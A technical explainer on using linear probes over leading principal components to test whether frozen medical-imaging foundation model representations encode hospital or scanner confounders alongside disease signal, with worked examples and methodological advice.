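# Linear probes on leading principal components as a test for confounding information in neural representations

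## Why hospital and scanner signals in a medical model's representation matter

Linear probing on leading principal components tests what information is easily accessible in a neural network's internal representation. In medical imaging, it is used to compare the signs of disease that a representation may carry with signs of the hospital or scanner that produced the image. Hospital signals are in themselves little indication of a patient's health, but in many datasets they correlate with the diagnosis. A model that learns them can do well in testing and then fail at a hospital where that correlation no longer holds.

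Most of these models are foundation models. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (Phuntsho, Abdullah and colleagues, 2026) defines these as models pretrained on data broad and diverse enough to support reuse across many later tasks. A common way to reuse one is to leave its weights unchanged ("frozen") and run new images through it. For each image, a chosen layer of the network outputs a vector, typically of several hundred to about two thousand numbers, called the image's representation or embedding. A small classifier trained on such vectors then makes the diagnosis. This reduces the need for labelled examples, since only the small classifier requires them, but every classifier built this way has to work with whatever information the frozen network put into the vector.

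### Two hospitals and a tumour detector

Suppose a team wants to detect tumour in patches cut from digital slides of lymph nodes. Hospital A is a cancer centre and hospital B is a general hospital. They use different stains and scanners, so A's patches are slightly pinker. A sends 900 tumour patches and 100 normal ones, while B sends 100 tumour patches and 900 normal ones. The team runs all 2,000 patches through a frozen foundation model and trains a classifier on the vectors it produces.

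A rule that ignores the tissue and calls every patch from A a tumour gets 1,800 of the 2,000 right, or 90%. It also scores about 90% on fresh patches from the same two hospitals in the same mix, so an ordinary held-out test would not reveal the problem. Its accuracy drops to 50% if both hospitals start sending tumour and normal tissue in equal numbers, and to 10% if the mix reverses.

Site means the hospital, laboratory or scanner and everything that goes with it, including the people it recruits. It is a confounder here, a variable associated with both the input and the medical label, so a model can use it in place of the disease to predict the label. The rule "A means tumour" is a shortcut, a decision rule that works on the training data through a confounder and fails where the confounder's association with the label changes.

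The case has a close real counterpart in CAMELYON16, a public set of lymph node slides from women with breast cancer at two Dutch hospitals. *Do Histopathological Foundation Models Eliminate Batch Effects?* (Kömen, Dippel and colleagues, 2024) deliberately built unbalanced training sets from it. In one, tumour was present in 12,500 of 15,000 patches from one hospital and 2,500 of 15,000 from the other. *Batch Effects In Brain Foundation Model Embeddings* (Tao, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested total confounding with brain scans from a study of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, taking all the patients from one site and all the healthy controls from another. The classifier reached 100% accuracy, compared with 61% when patients and controls came from both sites.

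Flaws in a representation matter more when the model is frozen, because one flaw can affect many classifiers. In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) trained a COVID-19 classifier on representations from a frozen X-ray model, using images pooled from two sources. Balanced accuracy (the average over the two classes) was 88.6% overall, but in the source that supplied the COVID-19 cases, the classifier wrongly flagged 40% of the negative images. They traced these errors to the frozen model, which represented pairs of COVID-19 images as similar largely because of text printed on them.

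### How site gets into an image

In pathology, almost every step between the patient and the digital file can affect the image. Laboratories freeze tissue or fix it in formalin, and each method produces its own artefacts. The colour of the standard stain (haematoxylin and eosin) depends on its formulation and on how long the slide sits in it. Scanners vary in calibration and resolution, and patients also differ between hospitals.

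*The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy* (Howard, Dolezal and colleagues, 2021) gave an early demonstration that neural networks can identify the hospital that submitted a cancer slide. The team trained networks to do this on slides from The Cancer Genome Atlas, a large American repository with contributions from many hospitals. They scored the networks by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen slide from a given hospital ranks above one from elsewhere (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). Across six cancers, the average AUROC ranged from 0.964 to 0.998. A network given the patients' clinical characteristics instead of the slides averaged only 0.623, so recorded differences between patients explain little of the signal. In a separate simulation with slides from a single hospital, the team added an artificial staining artefact to a random group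 of slides, and a network identified that group perfectly.

Howard and colleagues' more worrying result is that some medical predictions failed when networks were tested on hospitals they had not trained on. They trained networks to predict 58 clinical, genetic and demographic features, first with each hospital's slides split between the training and test data, then with each hospital's slides kept entirely in one or the other. Of the 56 features that were predictable under the ordinary split, 20 were no longer detectable under the strict one. The AUROC for predicting genetic ancestry from breast cancer slides fell from 0.798 to 0.507, which is about chance level. Predictions of tumour grade and the main histological subtypes hardly changed. The losses were mostly in features with no obvious visible basis in the tissue, which a pathologist cannot easily check by eye. Some of the lost features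 may still have been real, because the strict split can erase a true association that exists at only one hospital, and some of the mutations were rare enough for chance to play a part.

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) found that networks identified the hospital system behind a chest X-ray partly from the metal tokens that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left and right. At Mount Sinai in New York, the wards and the emergency department used portable scanners from different manufacturers, and the hospital's archive stored one department's images with black and white inverted. The researchers noticed this only when they later inspected the images by hand. Pneumonia labels were also much more common at Mount Sinai (34.2% of images) than at the National Institutes of Health (1.2%),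 so sorting the pooled images by hospital alone gave an AUROC of 0.861 for pneumonia. Part of the difference in pneumonia rates probably came from the labelling, since the Mount Sinai labels counted pneumonia as present even when a radiologist had only raised it as a possibility.

*Efficacy of MRI data harmonization in the age of machine learning* lists field strength, coils, reconstruction software and scan settings among the technical causes of differences between sites in brain MRI. Correcting brightness does not remove these differences. In *Image-encoded biological and non-biological variables may be used as shortcuts*, Souza, Wilms and colleagues (2023) reduced each scan to a map of how far local brain volumes departed from a standard atlas. A network still identified the correct site out of 41 for 54% of people, compared with 85% from the scans themselves. The maps mainly show anatomy,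 so some of the remaining signal probably came from differences in who was scanned at each site, though errors in fitting brains to the atlas may have contributed.

Hospital and scanner signals can be present in a model's representation before pretraining. Rahbar (2026), in *Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining*, found site as easy to predict from an untrained brain-MRI network as from pretrained ones. There is also little reason to expect pretraining to remove these signals. Kömen, de Jong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology* that most pathology foundation models learn without diagnostic labels, by methods designed to capture any differences in the data. Those differences include variation in stain.

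### Linear probes and principal components

A linear probe is a linear classifier trained on frozen representations to predict a chosen attribute. For a representation **x** it computes the score

**w** · **x** + b

that is, it multiplies each number in **x** by a weight, adds up the products and adds a constant b. A positive score means one class (tumour, say) and a negative score the other. Training adjusts only **w** and b. The boundary between the classes is always flat, a straight line when **x** has two numbers and a plane when it has three. The point of so simple a classifier is that it can do little work of its own, so if it succeeds, the information was already laid out in the representation in a usable form.

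Principal components describe the same vectors without using labels. The first is the direction along which the vectors vary most. Each later component is the direction of greatest remaining variance at right angles to all the earlier ones.

A toy version of the running case shows how the two ideas are connected. Each representation has two numbers. The first varies with the stain and centres on +5 for hospital A and −5 for hospital B. The second varies with the shape and crowding of the cells and centres on +1 for tumour and −1 for normal tissue. Patches scatter around these centres by about 0.3, and for now all four combinations of hospital and tissue are equally common.

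A site probe with **w** = (1, 0) and b = 0 makes practically no mistakes, and neither does a tumour probe with **w** = (0, 1) and b = 0. The variance is about 25 along the stain axis and about 1 along the cell axis, so the first principal component is the stain axis, with 96% of the total variance. If the team keeps only that component, the site probe works as well as before, but the tumour probe performs at chance. If the cells had produced the large spread and the stain the small one, the tumour probe would have kept working and the site probe would have dropped to chance. Variance measures how much the patches differ in some respect, whether or not that difference is medically relevant.

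The original mix of 900 and 100 can make a probe's accuracy misleading. The first component then tilts slightly but still mostly tracks the stain, and a tumour probe trained on it alone gets about 90% right because it can infer the hospital from the stain. In a real representation, stain and cell shape are each directions that combine hundreds of numbers, and neither direction has to line up with a principal component.

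### Availability and predictivity

Whether a classifier relies on a shortcut depends on both how reliably the shortcut indicates the label and how easily the classifier can extract it from the input. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) call these properties of a feature predictivity and availability in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*. In the running case, the hospital has a predictivity of 90%.

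To separate the effect of a feature's predictiveness from that of its availability, researchers generated artificial data with two hidden features and embedded both in a vector of 100 numbers, scaling one up to make it more available. When each feature indicated the correct label 90% of the time, neural networks relied more on the scaled-up one. With enough scaling, they did so even when it was the less predictive of the two. This is a concern for hospitals because cell shape may be a better guide to cancer than stain colour, yet a network may still rely on colour if it is more available.

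Scaling a feature up also increases its variance, which can move it into the leading principal components. In their 2024 comparison, Kömen and colleagues took site signals in the largest components as a sign of high availability, and suggested that this could explain why tumour classifiers trained on lopsided data made errors. The explanation fits their experiment only loosely, because their classifiers were linear. Hermann and colleagues found linear models relatively free of the bias towards highly available features, which appeared once they added a single nonlinear layer. A simpler explanation for a linear classifier's use of the hospital signal is that the hospital predicts the label in the lopsided training data.

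Linear probes can still be affected, though. In the toy example, a weight of 1 on the stain axis changes the score by 10 between hospitals, but changing it by 10 between normal tissue and tumour takes a weight of 5 on the cell axis. Training that penalises large weights or stops early therefore tends to favour the stain.

### Four questions about a site signal

Reports that a model "encodes" the hospital can mean quite different things, and different experiments are needed to establish them.

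| Question | What would answer it |
|---|---|
| Is site information present at all? | Any classifier, however flexible, that names the site above chance on held-out patients |
| Is it linearly available? | A linear probe that does the same |
| Does it lie in the high-variance directions? | A linear probe that still does so with only the first few principal components |
| Does a model rely on it? | Changing the site signal while leaving the disease alone, and seeing whether the output changes |

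A representation can contain information that a linear probe can't recover. If hospital A's patches sat in two opposite corners of a square and hospital B's in the other two, no straight line would separate the hospitals, but a small neural network could. This seems to be a minor problem in practice when probing for site. In the brain scans Rahbar studied, such a network scored within 0.02 of the linear probe, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. In pathology, the Berlin research institute BIFOLD reports that linear probes now also recover the hospital with 88–98% accuracy.

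The linear availability of a signal doesn't indicate how much of the variance it accounts for. In the toy example, a linear probe can read the tumour signal perfectly, even though the signal is in the component with 4% of the variance.

The truncation test checks whether a linear probe can detect site information and whether that information lies among the high-variance directions. It compares the accuracies of two probes, one for site and one for the medical label, trained first on the full representation and then on only the first *k* principal components. If the site probe succeeds, the information is present, but a failure would not prove it absent, since a nonlinear classifier might still find it.

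A classifier does not necessarily rely on a signal that dominates the representation's variance. In the toy example, the tumour probe with **w** = (0, 1) gives the stain no weight, even though the stain accounts for nearly all the variance, so changing a patch from hospital A's colours to hospital B's would leave its score unchanged. A classifier can also put a large weight on a direction with very little variance. There is good evidence that classifiers built on frozen pathology models do use site when it helps predict the diagnosis in the training data. For example, *Do Center Biases Propagate?* (Carretero, Meseguer and colleagues, 2026) strengthened the link between hospital and diagnosis in the training data and found that accuracy fell. Comparing probe accuracies does not test how a classifier's predictions respond to such a change.

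## Training probes for disease and site on the full representation

The scores of the two probes on the full representation are the baseline for every later comparison, so a mistake at this stage can make one signal look too strong throughout the test.

### Choosing a layer and a pooling method

The balance between site and disease information can change from layer to layer. Rahbar probed brain-MRI networks at five depths. In the network pretrained on brain scans, the site score rose from 0.71 at the shallowest depth to 0.95 at the deepest, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best score for sex, age or autism diagnosis peaked at 0.41 in the middle and fell to 0.25 at the deepest layer. The gap between the site score and the best of these other scores grew from 0.49 in the middle to 0.70 at the deepest layer, which is the kind of layer people most often reuse. In scans from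 a second group of hospitals, the site score levelled off after the middle of the network, so a team can't assume that the pattern in one dataset holds in another.

Whether probes detect a shortcut can also depend on which layer they read. Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, attached 17 linear probes along the frozen image network of MedCLIP, a model trained on chest X-rays and medical text. The probes predicted disease rather than site, and the researchers measured confidence as the distance of the predicted probability from 0.5. For pneumothorax (a collapsed lung), they compared images with and without a chest drain, a tube inserted to treat the condition. Confidence stayed low in every group through the first 13 of the network's 16 blocks. It then rose to between 0.35 and 0.41 for images with a pneumothorax.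 Among images without one, it was higher when a drain was present. Probing only the tenth block would not have revealed this difference.

Pedersen and colleagues grouped a Spanish dataset by scanner manufacturer and found that confidence jumped as early as the third block. This is weak evidence about scanners, because only four of the positive test images came from one manufacturer's machines, and that manufacturer's images also had a letter R in the corner. The curves also show confidence rather than accuracy, so they don't indicate how well a probe could identify the scanner at each depth.

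Most layers output a separate vector for each region of the image, and the team has to pool these into one. Pooling usually means averaging, which tends to favour site. If a lesion fills one cell of a 7 × 7 grid, averaging shrinks its effect to a forty-ninth, while a stain that shifts all 49 cells equally keeps its full effect. Many pathology models also compute a class token, a single vector that summarises the whole image. The choice also affects the size of the representation. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen, 2025) describes a version of the pathology model Virchow2 with only the class token (1,280 numbers) and one that adds the average over regions (2,560 numbers).

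A network may still be useful for a disease even if probes on its pooled vectors score low. In *Multi-Granularity 3D Kidney Lesion Characterization from CT Volumes* (2026), probes on averaged features from a frozen CT network detected kidney abnormalities with a best AUROC of 0.605, using features from the fourth of five stages. Fine-tuning the whole network gave an AUROC of 0.840.

A sensible default is to train both probes on the same vectors, taken from the layer that the diagnostic classifier will use, with the same pooling. If the team tries several layers, it should report the results for all of them, since reporting only the most striking one would exaggerate the result.

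### Balancing hospitals against diagnoses

Suppose that in the running case, with its mix of 900 and 100, a representation held information about cell shape but none about stain or scanner. A site probe could still learn to assign every tumour patch to hospital A and every normal patch to hospital B, and it would be right 90% of the time because tumours are more common in A's patches.

Carretero and colleagues measure how closely site and label are tied with a statistic called Cramér's V, which runs from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (as closely tied as possible):

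V = √( χ² / (M × min(classes − 1, sites − 1)) ), where χ² = Σ (O − E)² / E

M is the total number of samples, and the sum runs over every combination of site and label. For each combination, O is the actual count and E is the expected count if site and label were unrelated. In the running example, E is 500 for all four combinations and each O differs from it by 400, so χ² = 4 × 400² / 500 = 1,280 and V = √(1,280 / 2,000) = 0.8.

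The simplest remedy is to keep only 100 patches of each combination, with equal numbers of each within the training set and within the test set. This discards 1,600 of the 2,000 patches but brings V to 0. A site probe that uses only cell shape then scores 50%, as does a tumour probe that uses only stain.

The team has to balance the examples it gives the probe, which in pathology are usually patches. CAMELYON16's slides are already close to balanced. Radboud University Medical Center supplied 95 tumour slides and 150 normal ones, and University Medical Center Utrecht supplied 65 and 89, which gives a V of about 0.03. But Kömen and colleagues found an average of 508 fully tumorous patches per tumour slide from Radboud and 993 per tumour slide from Utrecht. A team that used them all would have about 48,000 tumour patches from Radboud and 65,000 from Utrecht, even though Utrecht has fewer tumour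 slides.

With more hospitals, some combinations of disease and site may not exist. The data that de Jong and colleagues used covered five cancer types and five centres from The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), but only three of the centres supplied liver cancers. A site probe can therefore use features of liver tissue to rule out the other two centres, without using differences in staining. Even in a balanced dataset, labels that the team did not balance can still differ between sites. In the lung cancer set that Kömen and colleagues built from five TCGA sites, 11 of the 38 slides from one site came from stage IIIB cancers, while three of the other sites had none.

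### Splitting by patient

Patches from one slide share a patient, a diagnosis, a stain and a scanner. If some of them are in the training data and others are in the test data, a probe can predict both site and diagnosis correctly by learning to recognise the slide, without learning anything that generalises to new patients.

Performance inflation from having the same patients in the training and test sets varies widely. Bussola and colleagues compared ways of dividing pathology data in *AI slipping on tiles* (2019). According to *Auditing Data Leakage in Whole-Slide Image Multimodal Benchmarks* (2026), they found that performance rose by up to 41 percentage points when patches from one patient were in both sets. The effect was much smaller in *Tumor-area mitosis proportion as an image-derived mitotic phenotype*, a study of lung cancer slides in which 67 of 478 patients were in both sets.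 Its AUROC fell from 0.92 to 0.89 when the researchers split the data by patient.

Splitting the data by slide isn't enough if some patients have several slides. *Artificial intelligence and triple negative breast cancer* recommends keeping all of a patient's patches, slides and tissue blocks in the same split, and splitting the data before any normalisation, feature selection or tuning.

Each patient should appear in only one part of the split, but every hospital has to appear in both, because a site probe can't predict a hospital that was missing from its training data. The medical probe should use the same split so that the two scores are comparable. Its score then measures performance on new patients from hospitals in the training data. Testing it at a new hospital requires the stricter kind of split that Howard and colleagues used.

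The number of patients also limits how precise a score can be. The five-site lung cancer set has about 250,000 patches, but they come from only 210 patients. A test set with 30% of the patients has about 63 people, or roughly 13 per site, so a few unusual slides can shift the score noticeably.

### Fitting the two probes

The numbers in a representation can have very different scales, so before fitting, the team standardises each one by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. In the toy example, this puts the stain and cell axes on the same scale, so a penalty on large weights no longer favours the stain. In a real representation, stain and cell shape are each spread over many numbers, so standardising only partly removes this bias.

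The team should calculate the means and standard deviations for standardising from the training patients alone, or information about the test patients leaks into the preprocessing. Standardising also changes the variances that determine the principal components, so before truncating, the team has to decide whether to standardise, and then apply the same choice to both the full and truncated probes.

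Logistic regression turns the probe's score into a probability. For a standardised representation **z**, the probability of tumour is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(**w** · **z** + b))

Training adjusts **w** and b to give the correct labels high probabilities, with a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared weights. If there are more than two sites, each site has its own weights, and the probe predicts the site with the highest score.

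The probe has a penalty because representations are long and patients are few. Rahbar trained on 70% of 546 people, about 380, and the deepest layer gave 768 numbers for each. With more numbers per person than people, a flat boundary can usually fit any labels perfectly, even random ones. A perfect training score is then meaningless, and a probe without a penalty may fit a lot of noise.

Rahbar used one fixed penalty strength for every classification target. Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026), in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, tried 15 strengths across 12 orders of magnitude in each run and kept the one with the best balanced accuracy on validation data. Kömen and colleagues instead trained for 20 passes through the data and kept the version with the lowest validation loss. For the truncation test, it seems best to tune the penalty separately for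 site and disease, as Grisi and colleagues' method allows, because a single strength might suit one target but not the other.

### Scoring against chance

A probe can get high plain accuracy by always predicting the most common class. In the Spanish X-ray data, 82 of the 21,770 test images showed a pneumothorax, so a probe that never predicted one would be 99.6% accurate. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracies on each class, would be 50%.

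With K classes, a probe that ignores its input has an expected balanced accuracy of 1/K, however uneven the classes are. If it picks each class a fixed fraction of the time, those fractions are also its expected shares of correct predictions, and they add up to 1. The chance level is therefore 50% for tumour against normal tissue but only 20% for five sites, so the raw scores aren't comparable. Rahbar corrects for this with

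d = (balanced accuracy − 1/K) / (1 − 1/K)

which is 0 at chance and 1 for a perfect probe. A balanced accuracy of 60% gives d = 0.20 for two classes and 0.50 for five. The correction makes such targets only roughly comparable, as Rahbar points out, since telling five scanners apart and telling tumour from normal tissue are still different tasks.

The correction also changes how large a drop in accuracy looks, which matters when comparing probes before and after truncation. Grisi and colleagues give the example of two drops in a two-class task, from 60% to 50% and from 95% to 79.2%. Both lose a sixth of the original accuracy, but the first loses all of the accuracy above chance, while the second loses about 35% of it.

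Rahbar sets negative values of d to 0. This is harmless for a strong signal, but it biases the average upward for a weak one. A probe with no predictive power scores slightly above chance on some splits and slightly below on others, so setting the negative values to 0 makes the average positive. A team that expects weak signals should keep the negative values.

A single split can mislead. On one split of Rahbar's data, a probe for autism diagnosis scored 0.241 on one network and 0.084 on another, but averaged over 50 random splits, the difference was only 0.023. Even the much stronger site scores moved by 0.03 to 0.05 from split to split. Rahbar therefore reports the mean over 50 splits with the range of the middle 90%. Because all 50 splits reuse the same people, this range reflects variation from how the data are split, but not how much the score would vary with new patients or hospitals.

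### What the probes find in pathology models

In 2024, many researchers hoped that pretraining on large, varied collections of slides would make pathology models unaffected by differences between hospitals. Kömen and colleagues tested nine models, from 11 million to 1.1 billion parameters, on the five lung cancer sites and on CAMELYON16. They took about 50,000 patches per site, split them by patient and trained three classifiers to predict the site. One was a linear probe; the others were a nearest centroid classifier, which picks the site whose average vector is closest, and a nearest-neighbour classifier, which takes a vote among the five most similar training patches.

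For most models, the linear probe was over 90% accurate on the five lung cancer sites, and it was almost perfect on CAMELYON16. The two distance-based classifiers mostly exceeded 75% on the lung cancer sites and 90% on CAMELYON16. More recent models, which did better on medical tasks, generally had stronger site signals.

The researchers repeated the experiment after stain normalisation, which recolours every patch to match a common reference. Accuracy fell for all the models, but linear probes mostly stayed above 80% on the lung cancer sites and above 97% on CAMELYON16. An accuracy of 80% across five sites is 0.75 on the chance-corrected scale. Accuracy fell more for the distance-based classifiers. Kömen and colleagues inferred that normalisation removes the dominant part of the site signal and leaves subtler parts that a linear probe can still use.

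That experiment had a site probe but no medical probe. De Jong and colleagues trained both on the same 2,000 TCGA patches. Across ten foundation models, logistic regression identified the cancer type with 69–83% accuracy and the medical centre with 93–99%. Each task had five classes, so the chance levels are about the same, and accuracy was higher for the centre with every model. The size of the gap is less certain, because some patches may not show enough tissue structure to reveal the organ, which would lower the cancer accuracy. De Jong and colleagues also took ten patches from each slide and don't mention keeping each slide's patches in the same cross-validation fold, so both accuracies may be too high.

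PathoROB, a benchmark that Kömen, de Jong and others published in *Nature Communications* in June 2026, addresses the problem of balance by using probing datasets with equal numbers of patches for each combination of tissue class and hospital. The team trained linear probes for tissue class and for hospital on 20 models, with 20 repetitions on each of three datasets. The 88–98% accuracy that BIFOLD reports for predicting the hospital comes from this experiment.

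Grisi and colleagues tested their own panel of 20 pathology models on the same three datasets, using nearest-neighbour classifiers instead of linear probes. The table gives the range of their results across models, converted here to the chance-corrected scale.

| Dataset | Tissue classes × hospitals | Patches per combination | Tissue class score | Hospital score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon (lymph nodes) | 2 × 2 | 5,100 | 0.85–0.98 | 0.83–1.00 |
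| TCGA 4×4 (four cancer types) | 4 × 4 | 360 | 0.51–0.84 | 0.31–0.71 |
| Tolkach ESCA (oesophagus) | 6 × 3 | 500 | 0.89–0.98 | 0.30–0.91 |

The hospital was easier to predict than the tissue class for 11 of the 20 models on Camelyon, one on TCGA 4×4 and none on Tolkach ESCA. So de Jong and colleagues' finding that the hospital is always easier to predict doesn't hold for every dataset and classifier.

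The type of classifier seems to account for much of the difference. Averaged over the three datasets, Grisi and colleagues' nearest-neighbour classifiers identified the hospital with a balanced accuracy of 66–89%, depending on the model, compared with 88–98% for PathoROB's linear probes. The comparison is rough because the two sets of models differ somewhat, but it fits the pattern from 2024. A nearest-neighbour classifier uses overall distances between vectors, which depend mostly on high-variance directions, so it can miss a hospital signal that a linear probe recovers from a low-variance direction.

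## Keeping only the leading principal components and probing again

The second half of the test replaces each full representation with its coordinates along the first *k* principal components and trains both probes again. The patients, the balancing and the scoring stay the same, so only the probes' inputs differ between the two sets of scores.

### The procedure

Take *n* training representations **x**₁ to **x**ₙ, each with *d* numbers. The team first computes their mean and their covariance matrix:

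**μ** = (1/n) Σ **x**ᵢ

**C** = (1/(n − 1)) Σ (**x**ᵢ − **μ**)(**x**ᵢ − **μ**)ᵀ

**C** is a *d* × *d* table whose diagonal holds the variance of each number and whose other entries show how pairs of numbers vary together. Its eigenvectors **v**₁, **v**₂ and so on are the principal components, and the eigenvalue λⱼ is the variance along **v**ⱼ. With the first *k* eigenvectors as the columns of a matrix **V**ₖ, the truncated representation is

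**z** = **V**ₖᵀ(**x** − **μ**)

Each of the *k* numbers in **z** is the image's position along one component. Test images go through the same formula, with **μ** and **V**ₖ computed from the training patients.

```
for each random split of the patients:
    mu, V = mean and ordered eigenvectors of X_train
    for each target in (site, medical label):
        full[target] = score of a probe tuned and trained on X_train
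        for k in (1, 2, 5, 10, 20, 50, 100, ...):
            Z_train = (X_train - mu) · V[first k columns]
            Z_test  = (X_test  - mu) · V[first k columns]
            part[target, k] = score of a new probe tuned and
                              trained on Z_train, tested on Z_test

retention[target, k] = mean of part[target, k] / mean of full[target]
```

Scores are corrected for chance. Dividing the average scores, rather than averaging the ratios from each split, keeps one split with a near-zero full score from dominating the result.

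A truncated probe is also a probe on the full representation. *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations* (Yao, Anand and colleagues, 2026) writes out the substitution. If the truncated probe has weights **w**_z and constant b, then a full probe with weights **w** = **V**ₖ**w**_z and constant b − **w** · **μ** gives every image exactly the same score. Truncation therefore forces the probe to give the discarded directions zero weight. Under that restriction, an unpenalised probe can't fit the training data better than the full probe, but it may do better on new patients because it has fewer weights to overfit. Retention above 100% is therefore possible and doesn't necessarily indicate an error.

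### Measuring retention

Dividing the score after truncation by the score before it makes truncation look more harmless than it is. *TXL Fusion* (2025), a system for finding materials with unusual electronic properties, combines handcrafted features with 768-dimensional embeddings from a language model. The handcrafted features alone had a macro-F1, an accuracy measure averaged over classes, of 0.797. Adding the full embeddings raised it to 0.826, and adding only 50 principal components of them raised it to 0.821. Dividing 0.821 by 0.826 gives 99% retention, but the 50 components kept only 83% of the 0.029 that the embeddings added.

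For AUROC the chance level is 0.5, so retention is (AUROCₖ − 0.5) / (AUROC_full − 0.5). AUROC measures only how well a probe ranks patients, so it can stay the same while individual predictions change. In an example from *Optimal Stopping in Sequential Clinical Prediction* (2026), reducing 30 clinical features from a public breast cancer dataset to three components lowered the AUROC from 0.9947 to 0.9903, a retention of 99%. Yet the predicted probabilities shifted by about 0.12 (root mean square), and the Brier score, the average squared error of those probabilities, rose from 0.020 to 0.034. A measure such as the Brier score is therefore also useful when decisions depend on a fixed threshold.

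Retention is also unstable when the full score is low. If a disease probe's true score is 0.10 both before and after truncation, and each measurement can be off by 0.03, the computed retention could be anywhere from 54% to 186%. For weak signals, it is better to report the two scores and their difference, with the range across splits.

### Choosing how many components to keep

"The top 10%" can mean a tenth of the components or the leading components that together carry a tenth of the variance, and "90% of the variance" is a third rule. How much these rules differ depends on how quickly the eigenvalues fall. The table gives three made-up spectra for a representation with 1,000 components.

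| Variance of component *j* proportional to | Variance in the top 100 components | Components needed for 90% of the variance |
|---|---|---|
| 1/j | 69% | 473 |
| 1/j^1.5 | 95% | 40 |
| 1/j² | 99.5% | 6 |

With the slowest decline, keeping 90% of the variance means keeping nearly half the components. With the fastest, it means keeping six.

In features from medical images, the leading principal components often hold most of the variance. In *PCA-Enhanced Deep Features for Alzheimer’s Disease Stage Classification with EFMM*, the top 100 of 1,000 components of a network's features for brain scans held about 96% of the variance. *TransferGWAS of T1-weighted brain MRI data from UK Biobank* reports that ten components held 81% of the variance for one pretrained network and 92% for another, on the same scans. Keeping enough components to reach 90% of the variance would therefore mean keeping more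 than ten for the first network and ten or fewer for the second.

A variance rule has a further drawback in this test, because site differences contribute to the variance. In the toy example from the opening section, the stain axis carries 96% of the variance, so a 90% threshold keeps the stain axis and discards the cell axis. When the site signal is stronger, fewer components are needed to reach the threshold, so the rule is likely to discard more disease information.

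A dataset of *n* scans has at most *n* − 1 components with any variance, so Rahbar's roughly 380 training scans yield about 380 components even where each representation has 768 numbers. Keeping a tenth then means keeping 38 components, not 77. The later components are also poorly estimated when there are few patients. *Multimodal AI predicts clinical outcomes of drug combinations from preclinical data* (2025) used 172 gene-expression profiles of about 20,000 numbers each and kept 25 components, which left out about 35% of the variance. Keeping 60 or 100 made predictions marginally worse. The paper explains that the later components may mostly reflect technical and sampling noise.

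Fixing *k* across models also affects them unevenly. *A gene informed benchmark for BioScoring of pathology foundation models* (2026) projects every model's embeddings onto 768 components because that is the size of the smallest embedding. This makes the sizes match, but only the larger models lose the components beyond the 768th.

Testing many values of *k* avoids relying on a single cut-off, provided the team reports both the share of components and the share of variance at each value. *Slum Detection and Density Mapping with AlphaEarth Foundations* (2026) runs such a sweep for two tasks that use the same 64-number embeddings of satellite images. With 32 components, which held 98.1% of the variance, classifiers that detect slums kept 98–101% of the F1 score they reached with all 64. But one of the models that estimated slum density barely improved between 24 and 56 components, then gained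 0.046 from the last eight, a pattern that a single test at *k* = 32 would have missed.

### Scaling, pooling and penalties

Standardising each number before the decomposition can change the result. In the toy example, keeping one component without standardising leaves the site probe almost perfect and the tumour probe at chance. Standardising gives the stain and cell axes the same variance of 1, so any slight chance correlation between them makes the first component a diagonal that mixes the two equally, and both probes score about 75%. In a real representation, a component ranks high after standardising when many numbers vary together, whatever their original scale. Leaving the numbers unstandardised seems the better default, since the aim is to find which differences dominate the representation as the network produced it. Running both versions shows how much the result depends on this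 choice.

Whichever version the team runs, it has to compute the means and standard deviations across all hospitals together, because adjusting each hospital separately before the truncation test would erase much of what the site probe is supposed to find. Pritha, Wang and Hu (2026), in *Auditing Liver Fibrosis Staging under Scanner Shift*, standardised lymph node representations separately within each hospital. Linear probes identified the hospital with an AUROC of 0.978–0.999 before this step and did no better than a probe with no features after it. Subtracting only each hospital's mean also removes much of the hospital information. In *With foundation-model features, aggregator complexity does not improve cross-hospital discrimination* (2026), a study of stomach slides, this subtraction cut a nearest-neighbour classifier's accuracy at identifying the hospital from 0.910 to 0.709, where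 always guessing the largest hospital gives 0.52.

The images used to compute the components matter just as much. The covariance of pooled data is the covariance within sites plus the covariance of the site averages. If the team in the toy example computed components from hospital A alone, the second term would be zero, leaving a variance of 0.09 along the stain axis and 1.09 along the cell axis. The first component would then be the cell axis, and keeping only that component would preserve the tumour probe and reduce the site probe to chance, the reverse of the pooled result. An unbalanced pool has a similar effect. If 99% of the patches come from hospital A, the variance along the stain axis drops from 25 to about 1.08, just below that of the cell axis. For comparing site and disease, it is sensible to use a pool with equal numbers of patches from each combination of the two, like the pool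 used to train the probes.

Whitening divides each coordinate by the square root of its eigenvalue, so that all *k* components have the same variance. This doesn't change what an unpenalised linear probe can fit, because the probe's weights can undo the rescaling, but it does affect classifiers that use distances. In *TabOmics* (2026), nearest-neighbour classifiers on gene-expression data averaged an AUROC of 0.892 with the genes themselves and 0.727 with principal components. *TabOmics* suggests that equalising the components' scales may partly explain the gap, since components that explain little variance then count as much as the leading ones.

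Penalties interact with truncation in a way that can make the test misleading. The effect is easiest to see in a least-squares probe, the kind that *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) analyses one principal direction at a time. With a penalty of strength α on squared weights, the weight on component *j* is

wⱼ = cⱼ / (λⱼ + α)

where cⱼ is the covariance between the label and the position along that component. With α = 0, the probe can use a direction however little variance it has. With α = 1, a component with a variance of 25 keeps 96% of its weight, while one with a variance of 0.1 keeps 9%. A strong penalty is thus a gradual form of truncation. If the full probe has one, it was already ignoring most of the low-variance directions, and removing them will barely change its score. Retuning the penalty for the full probe and again at every *k* makes it less likely that high retention is a by-product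 of the settings.

### Site in the leading components of pathology models

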